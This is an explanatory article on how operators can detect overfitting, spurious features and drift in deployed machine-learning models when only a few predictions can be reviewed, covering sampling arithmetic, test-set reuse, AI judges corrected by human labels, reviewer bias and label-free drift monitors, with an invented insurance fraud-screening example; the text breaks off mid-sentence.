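# How to detect overfitting and spurious features in deployed models when predictions cannot all be reviewed

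## Overfitting, spurious features and drift

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer fits to examples and then applies to new cases. Insurers use such models to screen claims, and hospitals use them to read X-rays. A model's operator is the person or team responsible for it in use, whether or not they built it. Operators usually have far more predictions than anyone can check. A busy model may make millions a day, of which people can review a few hundred.

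Operators who suspect a problem tend to confuse overfitting, reliance on spurious features, and drift. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training examples, so it does worse on new cases of the same kind. A spurious feature is a signal that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the model was not meant to use. Drift is a change over time in the cases a model receives, or in how those cases relate to the right answers, and it may be harmless. The remedies differ. More training examples from the same source usually reduce overfitting but leave a spurious feature as predictive as before, and some drift needs no remedy.

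### Training, validation and test data

Builders start with cases whose correct answers, called labels, they already know. A label may come from a person who examined the case or from a later outcome, such as the result of a fraud investigation. Builders usually split these cases at random into three parts. They fit the model to the training data, compare candidate versions on the validation data, and hold back the test data for a final estimate of how often the chosen version is wrong.

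*Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains why the split between training and test cases matters. The model depends on the particular cases it was trained on, so its error on them is a biased estimate of its error on other cases. The test cases had no part in making the model, so measuring its error on them is ordinary estimation of an average.

Test data can easily lose that independence. Builders who repeatedly consult it while choosing between versions of a model are in effect fitting the model to it, although the damage in practice may be small. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Entrants could consult the public rankings repeatedly, while the final rankings were based on data that the organisers used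 only once. The paper finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. A model can also do well on test data by having memorised a patient, if one of the patient's X-rays is in the training data and another is in the test data.

### Overfitting

Write f for the model, x for the input of a case and y for its label. A loss function scores how wrong a prediction is; in the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With n training cases,

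training error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

true error = the expected value of loss(f(x), y) over fresh cases from the same source

overfitting gap = true error − training error

Computing the true error exactly would require unlimited labelled cases, so test error serves as an estimate. A model that errs on 1% of its training cases and 9% of its test cases has a gap of about 8 percentage points.

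A gap between training and test error is a symptom of overfitting, but the harm comes from errors on new cases. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that the best deep-learning models often do far better on their training data than on held-out data. Suppose one version of a model errs on 0% of training cases and 4% of test cases, and another errs on 5% and 6%. The first has four times the gap but is still the better model because it makes fewer errors on the test cases.

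These definitions depend mainly on the test data coming from the same source as the training data. Because the two sets differ only by chance, the test data can reveal overfitting but is little help in detecting a spurious signal present in both.

### Spurious features

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the difference with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When they moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller. Testing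 only on pictures with that layout could not have shown which of these rules the network had learned.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" uses "shortcut" for a rule that works on the training data and on fresh data from the same source, but fails when the link between feature and label changes. An overfitted rule works only on the training data. The paper describes a pneumonia detector that performed surprisingly badly on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

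A model that uses a spurious feature is also known as a Clever Hans model, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official commission found no trick, but in 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

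The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate once the cases are grouped by label and by whether a given feature is present. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use such groups for a task in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds and the spurious feature is the background. The table below uses the same task, with invented shares, to show the accuracy of a rule that predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" otherwise.

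| Group | Share of cases | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 49% | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 0% |
| Landbird on water | 1% | 0% |
| Landbird on land | 49% | 100% |

Average accuracy weights each group by its share, which gives 49 + 0 + 0 + 49 = 98%. If the four groups were equal in size, the same rule would score 50%. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, is 0%.

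A test set from the same source as the training set has roughly the same shares, so the background rule scores about 98% on both and the overfitting gap is about zero. The 2% of errors look like those any decent model would make, and a larger test set would only estimate the 98% more precisely. A model that judged the bird itself and scored 97% would lose the comparison by a point, even though it was 97% accurate in every group.

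The same averaging affects training. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, point out that standard training minimises average loss and takes no account of the spurious feature. In the bird example, the two mismatched groups can add at most two percentage points to the average error, so getting them right reduces it only slightly. Networks also tend to learn simple patterns first, and the background is often a simpler pattern than the bird.

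A model can overfit and rely on a spurious feature at the same time. Large networks sometimes memorise the few training cases that contradict the spurious feature, so the overfitting is concentrated in the smallest groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network that classified every bird in its training set correctly. On new birds, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group.

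### What makes a feature spurious

Someone who says that a model relies on a spurious feature is making three claims at once:

- The feature correlates with the label in the data. Anyone who holds the data can count this.
- The model uses the correlation. The data cannot settle the point, since a model may ignore a correlation that was available to it.
- The use is illegitimate. This is a judgement about the task, and no measurement of the model or the data will deliver it.

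*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A correlation is spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, and it leads to a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. The paper also uses the bird example. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious, even though the pictures and correlations would be the same.

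They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the data was collected. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature might appear only on the waterbird pictures because of who supplied them. The correlation with the signature is likely to fail as soon as pictures arrive from elsewhere, whereas a correlation in the world may hold for years and cause errors only in unusual cases.

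In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, but machine-learning researchers seldom apply that standard. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, analysed 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12 of them. Papers most often objected to a correlation because it would not hold on unseen data (44% of papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), social or ethical harm (28%) and because a person would not use it (18%); some papers gave several reasons. The causal standard would also serve operators poorly, because it would exclude usable predictors. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight: both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but the brightness of the night can help predict the tide.

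These grounds can conflict. A signal may predict well on new data and still be unfair, or it may be reliable and harmless but not something a human expert would use. An operator therefore has to decide which signals the task permits, and on what ground, before concluding from any measurement that the model has a fault.

### Drift

Drift concerns the incoming cases, so it can occur even when the model is sound. The mix of inputs may change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. The University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *distribution shift* distinguish this from label shift, in which the proportions of the labels change, and from concept shift, in which the mechanism connecting features to labels changes. Some apparent drift comes from faults in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs, such as an amount that starts arriving in cents instead of euros. *Counterfactual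 Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates such faults from changes in the population.

Data can drift a lot without harming a model's overall performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a model for detecting 14 conditions in 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. A statistical test detected the change that the pandemic brought, but the model's overall performance, measured by how well it ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, stayed roughly level. That measure averages over the 14 conditions, though, and in the researchers' experiments with artificial drift, the scores for single conditions moved more than the averages did.

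The size of a drift is also a poor predictor of how much a model's error will rise. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, ran two general-purpose forecasting models on traffic data under nine shifts, such as from weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, the models did as well as before or better. Yet in one dataset, the shift with the lowest measured severity raised forecast error by up to 29%. This mismatch arises partly because both models rescale recent readings by their own average and spread before forecasting. If every reading rises by 100, the forecast also rises by 100 and the error is unchanged, but the usual measure of distance between old and new data grows by 100. This explanation applies only to models that rescale in this way.

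Drift does the most damage when a model relies on a spurious feature. Suppose the four groups' shares of the bird pictures drift from 49, 1, 1 and 49% to 25% each. The background rule's accuracy falls from 98% to 50%, which exposes a fault it had before the drift, while the accuracy of the rule that judges the bird stays at 97%.

An operator who sees accuracy fall on new data thus has several candidate explanations. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a fall into parts. Let S be the old test set and D the source it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its source. Then

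error(S′) − error(S) = [error(D) − error(S)] + [error(D′) − error(D)] + [error(S′) − error(D′)]

The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test set, the middle one is the effect of changed cases, and the last is chance in the new sample. The researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain about one point of that. Tuning to the old test set was unlikely to be the cause, because the models kept almost the same ranking and the best ones, which had had the most opportunity to benefit from tuning, lost slightly less than the others. The remaining explanation is that the cases had changed, with the new images a little harder than the old ones.

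The formula's term for changed cases combines the effect of harder cases with the effect of a shortcut that has stopped working. To separate the two, operators need to measure accuracy for each group of cases, which is possible only if someone has already thought of the feature that defines the groups.

### The claims model

An invented example, the claims model, illustrates this difficulty. The model screens an insurer's claims for fraud, making 1,000,000 predictions a day, one per claim, and flags the claims it classes as fraudulent. Of the 100,000 claims in its training data, 2,000 used a certain form template, and 95% of those were fraudulent because fraudsters happened to favour that template at the time. By the time the model is in use, 0.2% of claims use the template, and half of those are honest.

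| | Training data | One day of use |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Claims on the template | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| of which fraudulent | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| of which honest | 100 | 1,000 |

The model flags 90% of the template claims, whether or not they are fraudulent. Each day it correctly flags 900 fraudulent ones, wrongly flags 900 honest ones and misses 100 frauds, so it is wrong on 1,000 of the 2,000. Of the four groups formed by template use and fraud, the model is least accurate on honest template claims, at 10%.

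The model's reliance on the template is not overfitting. In a sample of 2,000 claims, chance would move a fraud rate of 95% by about half a percentage point, so a fresh sample from the same period would have shown the same link between the template and fraud. On a test set from that period, 95% of the model's flags on template claims would have been correct, compared with 50% in use. The data has drifted: the template has become rarer and its link with fraud has weakened, because most of the fraud that made the flags accurate has disappeared. But honest claims on the template make up 0.1% of all claims in both periods, so the model would have wrongly flagged them at the same rate in either. The template counts as spurious because the insurer has decided that a form's layout is no evidence about the claim on it.

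The model makes 50,000 errors a day, an overall error rate of 5%, and the template accounts for 1,000 of them. If the insurer fixed the fault so that template claims went wrong no more often than the rest, the overall rate would fall from 5% to about 4.9%.

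## Checking a sample of predictions by hand

The simplest way to look for faults in a deployed model is to draw predictions at random, have people work out the right answers, and count the mistakes. The operator doesn't need a theory of what might be wrong, and can calculate beforehand how likely a sample of a given size is to include a fault that occurs at a given rate. A few hundred reviews are likely to turn up common faults but will often miss a rare one.

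### The arithmetic of random review

If a fault affects a fraction p of predictions, one randomly chosen prediction escapes it with probability 1 − p, and n of them all escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the invented claims model, template claims account for 1,000 errors in 1,000,000 predictions a day, so p is 0.1%. A reviewer who checks 500 random predictions has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one of those errors.

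In the same formula, setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. An operator who reviews n predictions and finds no cases of a particular fault can therefore be 95% confident that it affects less than about 3/n of all predictions. With 500 reviews, the fault could still affect up to about 0.6% of predictions, or 6,000 claims a day.

| Random reviews | Chance of at least one template error | Template errors expected | All errors expected | Upper bound if none appears |
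|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 0.5 | 25 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 | 150 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 500 | 0.03% |

A reviewer can also see a template error without noticing the template. In a sample of 500, the one template error (if there is one) is mixed in with about 25 others and looks like any other mistake. A reviewer would have to check 10,000 predictions to expect ten template errors. That sample would contain about 20 template claims, and the model would be wrong on half of them, compared with about 5% of the rest. A table that sorts errors by template would make the difference hard to miss, but someone has to think of making it. An operator who already suspected the template could review only template claims, which would take far fewer reviews.

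Random review is better at measuring the overall error rate. If 25 of 500 predictions are wrong, the estimate is 5%, give or take 1.9 percentage points. Reviews from different days can be combined, so 500 a day gives a sample of 10,000 after 20 days, provided that neither the model nor the claims change much in that time. But the overall error rate is of little use for detecting a rare fault. Fixing the template fault would lower the claims model's error rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, and an operator would need about 180,000 reviews to estimate the rate that precisely.

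### Fresh labels as a test for overfitting

A reviewed random sample also serves as a new test set, which the operator can compare with the old one. Suppose a model erred on 4% of 10,000 test cases before release and now errs on 5% of 2,000 fresh ones. The 95% margin on the difference between two error rates e₁ and e₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ cases, is

1.96 × √( e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁ + e₂(1 − e₂)/n₂ )

The gap is 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 1.03 points. It could be zero or two points, and 2,000 fresh labels are too few to tell. With 4,000 fresh labels and the same error rates, the margin would shrink to 0.78 points, which would be enough to rule out a gap of zero. No number of fresh labels can bring the margin below 0.38 points, because the old test set has its own sampling error.

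If the margin of error rules out chance, the formula from Recht and colleagues leaves two explanations for a gap: the test set made the model look too accurate, or the cases have changed since. Overfitting to the training cases should already show in the 4%, so it wouldn't explain the gap.

The operator can distinguish these explanations by testing the model on cases from the training period that nobody used for training, tuning or testing. If the model errs on about 4% of those as well, the test estimate was accurate and drift is the more likely cause. If it errs on 5% of them, the test estimate was too low, either because the model was tuned to the test set or because of leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training. The comparison requires thousands more labels, since it has to detect the same one-point difference. Old cases with known outcomes take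 less work to label, but an insurer tends to know the outcome only for claims that somebody investigated, and those are not a random sample.

Unused cases also have to be unrelated to the training cases, which is easy to get wrong. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines what kind of new case each test split contains in the UCR archive, a widely used collection of time-series datasets. In two of the datasets, the task is to recognise the surface under a robot from its sensor readings. According to the audit, the data for each surface are short pieces of one continuous recording, so the test split contains more pieces of the recordings used for training. Good test results therefore don't show whether the model would recognise the surface on another day.

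An operator who suspects that test data contains copies of training data can look for them directly. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) studies models that classify malicious software from pictures of its code. The paper compares one model's accuracy on test images that have a near-duplicate in the training data with its accuracy on the remaining test images. Both results come from the same trained model, so the size of the training set cannot explain a difference. The duplicated images might be easier to classify, however, so the paper also retrains models without duplicates and controls for the smaller training set. It traces the resulting loss of accuracy to test images that had a copy in the training data. On the dataset with the fewest distinct training images, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

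### How repeated use wears out a test set

Tuning to the test set makes a model's error look too low because the builder picks the version with the best score, and that score is partly luck. Suppose 30 versions of a model all have a true error rate of 4% and are scored on the same 10,000 test cases. Chance moves each score by about 0.2 percentage points, and the best of the 30 will on average show an error of about 3.6%. A builder who reports that score understates the error by about 0.4 points. This calculation assumes that the versions make independent mistakes. Real versions of one model share many of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

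Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much choosing a model by its test score inflates that score, using 36,000 models for image and language tasks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings, picked one version by validation score and one by test score, and compared the two on the test data. Picking by test score inflated the result on every benchmark, but often by less than other sources of noise, such as how the data happened to be split. In many runs both methods picked the same version. The ranking of different models hardly changed as long as all of them had the same advantage.

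The preserved ranking is reassuring for researchers who want to know which model is best, but an operator usually wants to know how often one particular model is wrong, and the ranking doesn't show that. The experiment also allowed only 30 tries, chosen without regard to earlier results, whereas builders may reuse a test set for years and adjust each new attempt based on the results so far.

Keeping the test cases secret removes only part of the problem, because each published score reveals some information about them. Public leaderboards have nevertheless held up well, and a common explanation, discussed in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026), is that builders mostly react to clear new records, which are rare. The paper shows that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports many criteria, since a model can then be the best in many different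 ways. In the worst case, the number of test cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the number of criteria is fixed, but with the square root if there are enough criteria. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm and multiplies the square root by ten.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. The attack submitted thousands of random rules for passing each question to one of two models, then combined the rules according to the feedback. When the attacker saw only an overall score, and only when it set a new record, the worst gap between reused and held-out data, taken at the 90th percentile of trials, averaged 4.1 points over the four benchmarks. The gap averaged 8.4 points when the attacker saw task-by-task scores for every submission, unless an earlier one had done at least as well on every task. In 95% of those trials,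 the attacker came first on the reused data but not on the held-out data. These were deliberate attacks with between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Still, an operator who judges every release by error rates for a dozen regions and claim types is closer to the more vulnerable case than one who looks at a single number. A simple precaution is to keep one labelled set that nobody consults until a release decision depends on it, and to replace it after a few uses.

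### Altered versions of the same question

Large language models have trained on so much text that an operator often cannot tell whether a test question is new to them. The operator can instead change the names, numbers or wording in a question and check whether the model still answers correctly. It should if it has learned the task, but may not if it has memorised the question.

Each original question and its altered version form a pair, and only pairs in which the model gets exactly one version right contribute to the difference in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 480 of 500 original questions correctly and 440 of the altered ones. It gets 50 right only in the original form and 10 right only in the altered form. The drop is (50 − 10)/500 = 8 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance cannot easily explain it. The altered questions could still be harder, so the operator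 should check that people, or a model that cannot have seen the originals, do equally well on both versions.

The largest recent test of this general kind is Google's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It uses new elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A question qualified as a seed only if it was simple for people and at least one of five current models had got it wrong in four tries. The final test has 544 prompts in families of four, each with one seed and three variations. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, says the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic.

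The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Under the benchmark's strict measure, a model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers each one correctly in all four attempts, 16 answers in total. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Much of that fall follows from requiring 16 right answers instead of one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of families, but it passed 92.4%. Its errors must cluster in a small number of families that it fails repeatedly, which suggests specific weaknesses more than a general tendency to err. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, but *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas,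 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, so some of that concentration comes from the test's make-up.

These results show how much can be missed by testing a case only once. They aren't evidence of memorisation, because Kelly and colleagues wrote the seeds from scratch and the models had no original version to memorise. They also don't estimate error rates in ordinary use, because a seed was included only if some model had failed on it. An operator can borrow the method by running each sampled case several times, with changes that don't affect the right answer. If the model's answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and the operator can tell this without a label.

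A model can make consistent predictions and still rely on a spurious feature. However often someone reworded the accident description in a template claim, the claims model would treat the claim the same way, because the template would still be there. Changing only one suspected signal is a separate test.

### Choosing which predictions to review

A simple random sample spends most of its labels on easy cases. Operators can get a tighter estimate from the same number of labels by dividing the predictions into strata, reviewing some strata more heavily, and correcting for that afterwards:

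estimated error rate = Σ (stratum's share of all predictions × error rate among its reviewed cases)

Many models output a confidence score with each prediction, which is a natural basis for the strata. Suppose 10% of the claims model's predictions have low confidence, and that 32% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is then 3.2 + 1.8 = 5%, as before. If the operator reviews 125 low-confidence claims and 375 others, they can expect to find about 40 errors in the first group and 7 or 8 in the second. The raw error rate in the sample is about 9.5%, because it overrepresents the claims where errors are common. Weighting each stratum's error rate by its share of all claims brings the estimate back to 5%. The margin of error is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a simple random sample of 500. A simple random sample would need about 800 labels to reach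 the same margin.

Operators can also give each prediction its own chance of review, higher where the model is less sure. To estimate the error rate, they then weight each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of review. A claim with a 1 in 10,000 chance therefore counts as 10,000 claims. If the model got that claim wrong, the estimated daily error rate would rise by a full percentage point, so very small chances make the estimate erratic. Giving some cases no chance of review is worse, because the estimate then leaves out any errors in them.

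This kind of sampling gives a better estimate of the average error rate, but it can make spurious features harder to find. A model that relies on a strong but illegitimate signal tends to be confident when the signal is present. If the claims model is confident on template claims, all 1,000 template errors fall in the high-confidence stratum, which now gets only 375 of the 500 reviews. The chance of seeing at least one of these errors then drops from 39% to 34%.

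### AI judges corrected by a human sample

A labelling budget can also cover more cases if an AI judge does most of the reviewing. An AI judge is a model, usually a large language model, that marks another model's outputs as right or wrong. It can mark 100,000 cases for less than people would charge for a few hundred, but its own mistakes distort the count of errors.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how a judge's errors distort measured accuracy. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model that is right 50% of the time will appear to be right 0.9 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 60% of the time, and a model that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right 87% of the time. The judge overestimates the accuracy of weak models and underestimates that of strong ones, and marking more cases does not correct this.

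A small human sample can correct the count. The method, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, generalised from an older technique in survey statistics, has the judge mark all N cases and people mark a random n of them. Writing 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction,

estimate = (judge's average over the N cases) − (average of judge − human over the n cases)

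Suppose the judge reports errors in 7% of 100,000 cases, and people then label 500 of them as follows.

| | Judge: error | Judge: no error |
|---|---|---|
| Human: error | 23 | 3 |
| Human: no error | 12 | 462 |

Of the 500 predictions checked by hand, the judge marked 35 as errors and people marked 26, so the judge overestimated the error rate by 9/500, or 1.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's rate of 7% gives an estimated error rate of 5.2%.

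The 26 human-labelled errors alone would have given the same 5.2%, so the gain lies in the margin. With human labels only, the margin depends on how much the errors themselves vary from case to case. With the judge, it depends mostly on how much the judge's disagreements with people vary:

margin = 1.96 × √( variance of (judge − human)/n + variance of judge/N )

There are only 15 disagreements here, and the margin is 1.5 points instead of 1.9. Without the judge, the operator would have needed about 820 human labels to get the same margin.

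With a worse judge the method can backfire. If the totals were the same but judge and people disagreed on 55 cases, the margin would be 2.9 points, and the operator would have done better to ignore the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ, which the method picks from the data. In the form that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives,

estimate = λ × (judge's average) + (average of human − λ × judge over the n cases)

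Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. In the first example, the best weight is about 0.65, which narrows the margin to 1.3 points. In the second, it is close to zero. Even with a good judge, the human sample limits precision, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that people who treat predicted labels as human labels when planning a study will collect too few cases.

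The correction assumes that the human-labelled cases come from the same pool as the rest. Operators are tempted to reuse last quarter's labels, and Lee and colleagues show that the estimate goes wrong if the model's accuracy has changed since. They recommend an older formula, which works backwards from the judge's error rates on correct and on wrong answers. It tolerates a change in accuracy so long as those two rates stay fixed:

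true accuracy = (share judged correct + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The denominator, J, is 0.6 for the judge above, so a one-point error in the numerator becomes a 1.7-point error in the estimate. At J = 0.1 it would become a ten-point error. Lee and colleagues tested the formula with seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. None of the judges gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone would have, though one did on an easier benchmark.

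The judge's error rates may also differ between models, which is a problem when an operator compares an old version with its replacement. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judge mark two models' answers to biology questions and found a J of 0.38 for one and 0.09 for the other. Correcting both models' scores with one model's error rates can produce a confident result in favour of the worse model, as it did in one of Fiedler's comparisons. It is safer to collect human labels for each version separately.

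Even a well-corrected estimate can miss a rare group entirely, because the correction applies to the average. About 100 of the 100,000 claims are template errors, so the 500 human-labelled claims include only 0.5 of them on average. If the judge also treats the template as a sign of fraud, it will approve nearly all the wrong flags on honest template claims, and the human sample will probably contain no example that reveals the mistake. The overall estimate of 5.2% can still be sound. If the judge catches the template errors, they are 100 among the 7,000 errors it reports. An operator could sort the judge's verdicts by group, but the 1.8-point correction is an average over all claims and may be badly off for the 200 on the template. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a correction with separate judge error rates for different parts of the data. This again requires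 someone to choose the parts and label enough cases in each.

Complaints sometimes reveal errors that a sample misses. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned and graded 247 students on their own programs, with no human check before the grades were recorded. Students filed 23 appeals, 13 of which came from one recurring error, and staff then corrected it for every affected student. An insurer might learn of the template in the same way, since 900 of its 1,000 daily errors affect honest claimants, who have a reason to object. The other 100 are frauds that the model let through, so nobody will appeal them.

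### Whether reviewers notice the errors

These calculations all assume that the human label is correct, but it often isn't, even when experts wrote it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, which found that 16 of the reference answers were wrong or physically impossible. When a model's error rate is low, even a few labelling mistakes distort the measured rate considerably. If the claims model errs on 5% of claims and reviewers independently mislabel 2%, the measured error rate is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 95 = 6.8%. In a sample of 500, that means nine or ten false alarms, compared with an expected 0.5 template errors. Having a second reviewer check every apparent error removes most of the false alarms with little extra work, but it doesn't find the errors that the first reviewer missed.

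Reviewers who can see the model's answer make a different kind of mistake, because they tend to go along with it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 physicians an incorrect AI classification and enough evidence to discover the error. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, half labelled by the AI as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient recovered. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the labels were meaningless.

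The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, but the ratings were still 67.6 and 47.2. The researchers also asked about attitudes to AI in the first experiment, and the labels influenced physicians with favorable views of AI no more than the others.

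Some deference to the AI was reasonable in this artificial setting, because the disease was invented, the physicians had no other information about the patients, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. A claims reviewer with a full file has more to go on. But the physicians got prompt feedback on every case, which claims reviewers usually lack, and most of them still failed to use it.

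When reviewers defer to the model, they undercount its errors. If they accept 40% of the claims model's errors as correct, a sample of 500 yields 15 errors instead of 25, and the error rate appears to be 3% rather than 5%. This also biases the corrected AI-judge estimate, which treats the human labels as correct. The obvious precaution is to have reviewers decide each case before they see the model's answer. Vinas and colleagues mention this design but did not test how much it would help.

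Operators can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by adding known errors to the review queue. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or about 60%, and find 15 errors in the real sample, then the sample contains about 25 errors. With only 50 planted errors, the true number could be from 20 to 32, before allowing for chance in the sample itself. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange for a fault that nobody has yet identified.

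## Monitoring predictions that have no labels

Software can check every prediction, which a team of reviewers can't, but only if it doesn't need the correct answers. Automatic monitors instead measure something that tends to change when accuracy falls. Some compare recent inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period, some estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, and some count how often several plausible versions of the model disagree. All of these methods rely on assumptions about how the data has changed, and unlabelled data can't confirm those assumptions.

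### Tests for a change in inputs or outputs

A drift test compares a recent window of data with a reference period in which the operator believes the model worked well. The simplest version counts how often a field takes a certain value. If the value had a share p in the reference period and appears k times among n new cases, then

z = (k − np) / √( np(1 − p) )

gives the change in standard deviations, the usual unit for chance variation. Chance alone moves z beyond 2.6 in either direction about 1% of the time.

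Suppose that in the invented claims model, the template's share of claims rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. A window of 50,000 claims, a little over an hour's worth, would normally contain about 100 template claims, with a standard deviation of 10. It would now contain about 300, which is 20 standard deviations above the normal count.

A monitor on the model's outputs is much less sensitive to the same change. Suppose the model flags 10% of all claims, or 5,000 per window, with a standard deviation of 67. It flags 180 of the 200 extra template claims, but it would have flagged about 20 of the ordinary claims they replace, so the total rises by 160. That is 2.4 standard deviations, too few for an alarm at the 1% level. However, the output monitor can respond to a change in a signal that nobody recorded, while the other monitor works only if the insurer tracks the form template.

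Fields with many possible values need a different statistic. The population stability index, which is common in credit scoring, sorts the values into bins and adds up, over all bins,

(current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

Operators often treat an index above 0.2 as drift, but chance alone makes the index positive. With ten bins and a large reference set, it averages about 9/n for a batch of n cases. For 50 cases that is 0.18, so chance can easily push the index past 0.2. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data without drift. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 cases, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on none with 300.

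A test may raise few false alarms only because it raises few alarms at all. Singh tried maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the fields jointly, and it raised almost no alarms when there was no drift. At its default settings, it also missed nearly every shift that Singh created by adding 5 to 20 years to people's ages. An operator who checked only for false alarms would have thought the test excellent despite these misses. This was a small simulation on one dataset, and other settings might have done better.

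Even a well-tuned drift test measures only change, and many changes are harmless, as the Canadian X-ray study found when COVID-19 appeared. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a shift in a model's predictions can be seen without labels but does not by itself show that the model is performing worse.

### Accuracy estimated from confidence

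The plain average of a model's confidence scores is a poor guide to its accuracy, because models tend to be overconfident on data that differs from their training data. An average of 93% would mean that about 93% of predictions were right only if the scores were well calibrated.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a correction called average thresholded confidence. It uses a score s(x) that is higher when the model is more confident, and a set of labelled cases from the old data. The operator chooses a threshold t so that

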